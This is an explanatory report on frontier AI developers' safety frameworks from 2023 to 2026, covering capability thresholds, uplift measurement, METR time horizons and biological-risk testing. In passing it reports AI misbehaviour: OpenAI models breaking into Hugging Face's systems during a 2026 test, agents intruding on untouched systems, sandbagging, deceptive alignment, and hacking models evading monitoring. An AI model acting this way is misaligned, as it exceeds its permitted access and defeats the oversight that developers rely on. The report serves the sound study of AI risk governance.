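# How frontier AI developers prepare for cyber, biological and economic risks

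## The three risks and how a safety framework works

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability currently available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023, these companies and others have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. The frameworks typically cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most do not cover job losses, which developers address through research, forecasts and policy proposals instead.

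### How each harm would come about

Large programs nearly always contain flaws that nobody has noticed. Some let an outsider read private data or take over the machine, and code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit. A flaw unknown to those who could fix it is called a zero-day. Once somebody reports a flaw, the software's maker writes a patch, which every organisation running the program has to install. This can take months where the equipment is old or has to stay switched on, and until it is done an attacker needs only one working exploit to get in.

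Finding software flaws and writing exploits used to take skilled people, who were scarce. A capable model speeds up both. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of it at once to search far more code for zero-days than a human team could. The model can also study a newly published patch, work out which flaw the patch repairs, and build an exploit for machines that haven't installed it yet. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first, but installing patches depends on maintenance schedules and staff, which are harder to speed up than the search for flaws. Even with no attacker involved, an agent (a model that takes many steps by itself towards a goal) may break into a system that nobody told it to touch.

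Expertise is the scarce requirement for building a biological weapon. Much of the underlying science is public, but written instructions omit much of what makes laboratory work succeed, which biologists learn over years from other biologists. Few people have this training, and very few of them want to cause mass death, which probably accounts for a large part of the world's current protection. A model that could explain, spot mistakes and advise after each failed attempt would take the place of the experienced colleague whom a would-be attacker lacks. The attacker might be a complete novice or a trained group missing one speciality, and a model could help one of these a great deal and the other hardly at all. The harm is also harder to reverse than that of a computer intrusion. A software company can sometimes release a fix in days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and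 distribute.

AI can cause job losses without an attacker. Suppose a firm pays people to answer customers' letters, and a model can answer them acceptably for a tenth of the cost. The firm may cut staff, hold down pay, or keep everyone and stop hiring beginners, which closes the usual way into the trade. The term "labour disruption" covers all of these outcomes. But lower costs can also raise demand for the work, and some employees become more productive and better paid. The net effect therefore has to be measured, and it may differ between occupations.

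Developers regard a cyberattack or biological attack involving their model as a failure, because a customer has misused the model, a thief has copied it, or the model has acted outside its instructions. A developer can block some misuse by detecting and refusing dangerous requests. This is easier in biology than in computer security, where a defender and an attacker may type the same question. Job losses, by contrast, can happen when the model works as intended, as when it replaces a clerk. Requests that eliminate jobs look exactly like requests that help people do their jobs, and the developer earns its income from both, so it cannot block labour disruption without withdrawing its product. The obvious remedies, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes, belong mostly to governments.

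### The parts of a safety framework

Frameworks differ in wording but follow the same sequence, which begins with naming a harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the three earliest detailed frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that each described the threat models it covered. A threat model is an account of who might do what with an AI system. It has to be specific enough to test, such as "a person without laboratory training uses the model to produce a known pathogen" rather than just "biological risk."

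Next the developer sets a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer writes it down before a model reaches it, so that it makes the commitment when no model is waiting for release. Most later disputes are about the wording. A threshold such as "significant help" requires judgement, so the developer can interpret it in its own favour. A numerical threshold is firmer, but the number may come from a test that only loosely resembles the real harm.

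Developers then test the model, using methods that range from cheap sets of exam-style questions, through simulated attacks and red-teaming (trying to make a system fail or cause harm), to trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. A poor score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or that it refused to try. According to METR, developers therefore aim to draw out a model's full capabilities, and plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Testing matters during training because employees may use a model, or thieves may steal it, before any customer sees it, and after deployment because users find better ways to use it. A model that fails easy questions despite the testers' serious effort probably lacks the harder skill. Passing them doesn't show whether it can help with the real task, so the developer can then run a slower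 and more expensive trial or apply the safeguards as a precaution.

Safeguards fall into two groups. The first guards against misuse by users. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts, reserve certain abilities for vetted customers ("trusted access"), and run a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Testers attack these safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help it is meant to refuse. The second group protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifier, so a good classifier offers little protection against a capable thief if the weights are poorly guarded.

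The developer then decides whether to release the model to everyone, release it with some abilities restricted, hold it back, or stop training. This is the weakest step, because the company that wrote the threshold and ran the tests also earns money from the release. The early frameworks contained only intentions for dealing with this conflict of interest. According to METR, developers would explore oversight by third parties or boards. Finally, the developer publishes a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually in a system card. Outsiders can then compare what the company did with what it promised in its framework, as far as the report's detail allows.

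### What "uplift" measures

Many thresholds rest on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. In an invented example, 10% of novices succeed at a laboratory task without the model and 25% succeed with it. The uplift can be given as a ratio, 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, or as a gain, 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. Either number alone can mislead, as two more invented cases show.

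| Invented case | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Gain | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard task | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 15 points | 150 |
| Very hard task | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 points | 15 |
| Easy task | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 15 points | 150 |

A developer that sets its threshold at "twice as likely to succeed" would act on the very hard task and ignore the easy one, even though the model adds ten times as many successes on the easy one. With a threshold of "ten points", it would act only on the easy task. The gain in points is usually more useful for judging harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of additional successes. But even a gain of 1.5 points matters if each success could kill thousands of people. The ratio is also undefined when nobody succeeds without the model, because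 calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

Small samples also make such results hard to interpret. With 20 people in each group, success rates of 10% and 25% mean that two people succeeded without the model and five succeeded with it. If the model made no difference and the same seven people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put five or more of them in the group with the model about one time in five. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work are slow and expensive, so researchers are constantly tempted to use small groups.

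The comparison group matters as much. If success rises from 10% to 15%, then 20%, then 25% over three generations of models, and each trial uses the previous model as its baseline, no trial finds a ratio above 1.5, even though the success rate has grown to 2.5 times its original level. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, used an older model as the baseline. It randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is also uplift, but it measures time saved by people who could already do the work, not how many novices would succeed at something they could not otherwise do.

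### How quickly the models change

All of this takes time, and the 50% time horizon gives an idea of how much is available. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Testers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)), where *a* and *b* come from the fit, and the horizon is the value of *t* at which this equals one half. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone, and the model usually finishes sooner than the person.

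In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The horizon had therefore doubled at least four times in about fifteen months, an average of at least once every 3.75 months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019.

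The upper end of that range is uncertain. METR's running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had. According to the chart's log, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting on 3 March 2026, which it said lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The 60-minute figure predates the correction, but reducing it by a fifth would only make the later rise steeper. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set contained few very long tasks and people had only guessed the human time for many of them. She also conceded that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, already looked much too low in early March.

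Outside statisticians have mostly upheld the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The easier range is between 2 and 30 minutes, so it cannot explain the rise from one hour to sixteen.

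METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence that progress is fast and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. Results were poor on work that needs judgement, and METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

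How far such results carry over to ordinary work is disputed. Naam calculates from company data that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, dozens of times shorter than the benchmark trend implies (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him on how capable models are now, but less clearly on how fast they are improving. Agents there completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, which is far from reliable but up from 23% in March. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on the group's own tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

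This gap matters more for some of the three risks than for others. Jobs depend on context, involve working with colleagues and have goals that no program can score, and METR gives these as reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Hacking is much more like METR's tasks, some of which are cybersecurity tasks, because an exploit either works or does not. The horizon provides hardly any evidence about laboratory biology, because no software task involves physical lab work such as growing cells.

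For cyber risk, the pace can be taken roughly at face value, and companies update their policies slowly by comparison. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, nine months apart. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows nearly fivefold in that time.

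## The first safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023

Anthropic published version 1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that set rules for how laboratories handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but whose help was still too unreliable, or too easy to find with a search engine, to matter much. Anthropic classified its own models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained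 an ASL-3 model.

Each level came with its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced them, a promise it rewrote in February 2026. A model can become dangerous partway through training, so to notice in time, Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards when better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and better tools can make a model more capable without a large new training run.

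Anthropic also added a safety buffer, intending its tests to flag a model while reaching the dangerous level would still take six times as much effective compute. Suppose a model passes its tests after training with an amount C of effective compute. If the buffer is right, the dangerous level lies beyond 6C, and the next tests come at 4C at the latest, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. If the true buffer were only 3, the model could reach the dangerous level at 3C, and Anthropic would not test it again until 4C unless the three-month date came first. The scheme therefore depended on a forecast of what a model could do after several times more training.

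### OpenAI's beta framework, December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared three months later. It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI planned to score every model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. The first score also covered versions of the model specially trained for the misuse in question, and the second determined what the company could do next.

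| Highest score in any category, with safeguards | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Barred | Allowed |
| Critical | Barred | Barred, except for work to make the model safer |

If a model's score without safeguards was high or critical, OpenAI also had to harden its security against theft of the model, since a thief would get the version without safeguards. A forecast alone could stop training. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. Training then stops until OpenAI has safeguards that would bring the score down to high.

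These rules are clear and, on paper, stricter than anything OpenAI has published since, but they left the company a lot of discretion in two ways. OpenAI counted limiting a model to trusted customers as a safeguard, so it could still sell a model at the high level to some people. It also specified what would follow from each score, but not which tests would determine the score. The sample scorecard had "X%" where the results and pass marks would go, and OpenAI called its levels speculative.

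OpenAI gave the daily work to a Preparedness team, which was to send a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and a new Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group could make recommendations to the chief executive, who made the decisions, and the board could overrule him. Independent outsiders would audit the scores as often as the company chose. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, to practise for emergencies that developed too quickly for its committees to handle in the usual way.

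### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments, May 2024

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, that describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The first version had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For each, Google DeepMind described measures to protect the model weights and measures to limit misuse after release. The company presented the document as exploratory and expected to implement it fully by early 2025.

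Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's beta framework had set the interval at a twofold increase. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice, not counting tests triggered by elapsed time. None of the three companies had strong evidence for its number. A shorter interval requires more testing but catches a sudden jump in capabilities sooner, and nobody knew how sudden the jumps would be.

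Days later, governments made safety frameworks, which three companies already had, an expectation for the whole industry. At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included those three, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, and firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

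That last promise is stronger than most of the frameworks written to fulfil it. The commitments were also voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and decided whether it had passed.

### What Anthropic admitted in October 2024

Anthropic was the first to report on how well it had kept its own rules. When it published version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed where it had fallen short in the first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late. In some tests it might have left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It also could not estimate with confidence how large a safety buffer its tests provided. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

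The three-day delay received attention because it was a plain breach, but it was the least important of the three problems, since a model does not change much in three days. Leaving out step-by-step reasoning was more serious because it can make a capable model look weak. The failure to estimate the buffer was the most serious, because Anthropic's fourfold interval made sense only if the buffer was more than fourfold. Without that estimate, Anthropic could not know that its schedule was safe. Its judgement that the risk was minimal is probably right for the models of 2024, because by most accounts they were well short of the thresholds, but the schedule does not support that judgement.

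In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger for a full assessment but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It applied the ASLs to sets of safeguards instead of models, and a model that reached a capability threshold would require the corresponding set. Before a decision, staff had to write a Capability Report on what the model could do and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections were adequate. Six months later, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its own new reports paralleled these.

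### OpenAI's version 2, April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta in April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The beta had the same economic threshold but described the human toll only as harm to "many individuals". OpenAI handles smaller harms through its ordinary usage policies.

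A risk has to meet five criteria before OpenAI treats it as a "Tracked Category", meaning that the company measures it for each covered release and prepares safeguards in advance:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would meet the definition above.
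4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI does not discuss job losses in the document, but the criteria help explain why such a framework leaves them out. Automation could easily cost workers hundreds of billions of dollars. The loss would build up over years, though, and governments have ways to soften it, so it would probably fail the fifth criterion.

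OpenAI removed persuasion because, it said, the category did not fit its criteria, but it did not say which ones persuasion failed. It argued that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole, and mentioned its work on labelling the origin of images and text and its support for state laws on the subject. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, listed the measures that would cover persuasion instead: its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Those measures act on customers who misuse a model, but they set no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would withhold one. The beta version would have barred release of a model that, even with safeguards, could persuade people as well as someone who changes opinion across a whole country.

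Excluding persuasion was a choice that the nature of the risk did not require. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The argument that persuasion seldom kills thousands of people at once is still reasonable, and the beta's levels for persuasion were hard to test because no laboratory experiment can compare a model with a national leader.

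Five further risks became "Research Categories", which OpenAI considers potentially severe but cannot yet measure well or does not regard as direct causes of harm. They are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse on tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promised to study them, and some already affect its decisions. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, for example, it must work around it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

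This group included long-range autonomy, an ability that OpenAI had decided its methods were not yet mature enough to track. OpenAI's example of it was a cyberattack that no human directs. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm was far below the framework's definition of severe, but this was the first serious incident under the framework, and it came from long-range autonomy.

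### High and Critical

OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no practical part in its work, and kept two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold compares a novice helped by the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. For AI self-improvement, the baseline year is 2024. A fixed year keeps the baseline from rising with each generation of models, but the cybersecurity thresholds don't name one.

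At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model, and must protect the model from theft during development. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The reasoning is that a model able to write working attacks on many well-defended systems, or to help design a new pathogen, is dangerous inside the company too. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, so its default in all three categories was to halt further development until it had.

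If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, before its own staff use the model widely. The other two categories do not have this requirement. OpenAI reasoned that a model good at hacking might evade the monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which suit a company that updates its models often. It runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. For each test, it sets a score beforehand that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below these scores, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it is neither High nor Critical. If it reaches any of them, or if the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as an expert attempt to misuse the model or a laboratory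 study. If the model is over a threshold, staff then write a Safeguards Report on every identified way the harm could happen, the protections against it and the remaining risk. OpenAI first used this procedure for the launch of its o3 model the same month.

Version 2 also dropped an automatic trigger for testing. In the beta, each doubling of effective compute required new tests, even in the middle of training. Version 2 organises testing around releases, and OpenAI schedules tests during development only if its own forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk before release.

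### Who decides at OpenAI

Version 2 gives OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more duties than the beta did, but little more power. The group approves the threat models and judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he names, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes all the final decisions. He can also decide without consulting the group. In the beta, OpenAI promised to consult the board on appointments to the group, but version 2 does not repeat that promise. The board is the only internal check that can bind the chief executive. It can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

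Version 2 weakened the outside checks. In the beta, OpenAI had promised independent audits of the scores. Under version 2, it brings in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. It also "deprioritized" the safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, which is better for finding holes in a classifier but does not give managers practice in responding to an emergency that develops over a weekend.

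Version 2 assigns no duties to the Preparedness team by name, so OpenAI could reorganise the team entirely without violating the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework which account is correct.

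### The clause about rivals

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and few safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own requirements in the same area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

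The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If anyone can download a model that explains how to break into a power station, an attacker will use that one, and OpenAI's strict filters will mostly inconvenience its honest customers. This is a good argument when the other model is just as capable and has no protections. It gets weaker if the other model is slightly worse, harder to use or available only to some people, because attackers still gain something from OpenAI's model.

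The main objection is that other companies can reason in the same way. Suppose company A releases a model with weak safeguards, and company B lowers its own to just above A's. Company C then compares itself with both and does the same. Each step meets the condition of being more protective than the worst rival and adds little risk compared with the step before, yet the industry ends up with safeguards nearly as weak as A's. OpenAI intended the condition to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does prevent OpenAI from getting there first, but it sets no minimum that applies whatever rivals do. OpenAI therefore tied its High threshold in biology to the tools of 2021 but allowed its standard for adequate safeguards to change with those of its rivals.

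The public announcement is probably the most useful of the conditions, since it would let customers and governments object. But OpenAI could reach a similar result without one. In every ordinary decision on whether safeguards are adequate, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the company does not require itself to tell the public when it does so.

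### What the other companies cover

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025. The February version recommended a level of security for each capability threshold and addressed deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model deliberately undermines human control. The September version, its third, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended safety reviews, previously conducted before public release, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

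Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, in time for the Paris AI summit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft that month and a finished version in August. All four frameworks cover cyber and biological attacks, but they differ on the risks from AI systems acting on their own.

| Company | Version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Risks from the AI's own actions or from automated AI research |
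|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No category of its own |
| xAI | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes, with nuclear and radiological | Yes | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes, with nuclear and radiological | Yes | Automated AI research |

None of the four has a threshold for job losses.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a source for the five criteria in its own. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and works back to the steps an attacker would need. It stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" such an outcome, and holds back release if the model would help significantly without being decisive. A model does not "uniquely enable" an attack that another tool already makes possible, so Meta's definition includes the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI confines to an exception. Meta's decision before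 release also matters more than OpenAI's, because Meta has given away the weights of many of its models, while OpenAI can tighten its filters after release.

### Do the safeguards amount to a commitment?

AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors how AI companies handle safety, reviewed version 2 of OpenAI's framework soon after it came out. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned AI inside the company, which the beta version had covered in one sentence. But it considered the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate and was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

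OpenAI's framework sets no level of assurance, meaning how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, and against whom. A hypothetical level would be that ten experts, with a hundred hours each, find no jailbreak that yields useful help with a weapon. Instead, the framework requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group decides what is sufficient. Staff must choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but they choose it separately for each release, and the framework sets no minimum. An appendix lists things OpenAI might measure, such as how much effort a jailbreak takes and how soon the company fixes one, but gives no pass marks. The security section lists many good practices without specifying which attackers they have to keep out. By contrast, version 2 of Anthropic's policy names the groups that ASL-3 security should stop, such as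 criminal gangs and corporate spies, and excludes the most sophisticated state attackers.

The beta required a model to score no higher than medium with safeguards in place. OpenAI dropped this standard because it came to see the method as flawed. Running the same capability tests on a model with safeguards mostly shows that the model refuses those particular questions, and reveals little about whether a determined attacker could find another way to ask. OpenAI was right about this, and examining each safeguard separately gives better evidence, but OpenAI did not set a definite standard for that evidence to meet.

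Developers have a serious case for leaving such things open. Nobody in 2023 or 2025 knew which numbers were right, and a company that commits to a bad number has to follow it or break its word. In Anthropic's first year under its framework, the precise rule about dates led to a breach that made no difference to safety. A clear numerical standard can also give false comfort, because it may still be a low one. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying.

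These are mostly reasons to be flexible about methods. A company can let its engineers choose the safeguards and tests while still stating how much risk it will accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations work roughly like this, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) uses those industries as its example. OpenAI argues that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward for success). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that make aviation's rigour hard to match.

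AI Lab Watch's criticism therefore holds for the commitments in version 2. The document gives readers no standard for judging whether the safeguards on a High model were good enough, though they can check whether OpenAI published its test results and whether it stopped work on a Critical model for which it had specified no safeguards. The safeguards may still have been strong, and the evidence on that comes from people who attacked them.

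### The rewrite promised in August 2026

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical and would review it at least once a year. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices met new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

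On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated back to 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) repeated the date, which is only partly right. The definition of Critical in cybersecurity comes from the beta, with a few words changed, but the criteria, the two thresholds and the reports date from 2025.

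The new version had not appeared in public sources by 1 December 2026. OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, and the company's *Path to Astra* refers to the April 2025 framework. On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 November, describes safety cases and reviews that the company had already introduced.

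OpenAI had expected in 2025 to update the framework before it reached the Critical level, but it reached that level first. It had not promised to update the framework by then, and it did slow its work in August. It is harder to assess whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. It set out its requirements for Astra in posts on its website, and version 2 does not prohibit specifying the safeguards there. But changes to the framework have to go through the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI has not promised the same for posts.

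The practices in OpenAI's November post would fill a gap in version 2 of its framework, which concentrated on release. The Hugging Face break-in happened well before that stage. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The post is supposed to improve on version 2, but it is looser about who carries out the reviews. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 requires the group to assess every covered release.

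## Biological weapons: from early tests to active safeguards, 2024 to 2026

Developers first acted on their frameworks in response to biological risk. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July each applied stronger safeguards to a new model because they could no longer rule out that it could help someone make a biological weapon, though they had not shown that it could. Researchers have since run larger and more realistic tests, and the results depend heavily on whether the person using the model also has to do the laboratory work.

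### What the thresholds describe

A model reaches the High capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without human involvement once connected to laboratory equipment.

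Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is similar to OpenAI's High threshold. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background, and OpenAI defines "novice" similarly.

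The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. In its footnotes, Anthropic explains that there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world, and that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Its baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

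This wording dates from 26 May 2026. CB-2 previously covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which adds that Anthropic called the change a clarification. It looks like more than that, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a specialist, which makes the new standard harder to meet. The difference mattered two weeks later for Anthropic's most capable model.

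### Tests on paper, 2024 and 2025

The first large studies, in January 2024, tested plans and answers instead of laboratory work. At RAND, an American think tank, Mouton, Lucas and Guest gave small teams up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, only a large gain would have been. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

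Scores on written tests then rose quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026).

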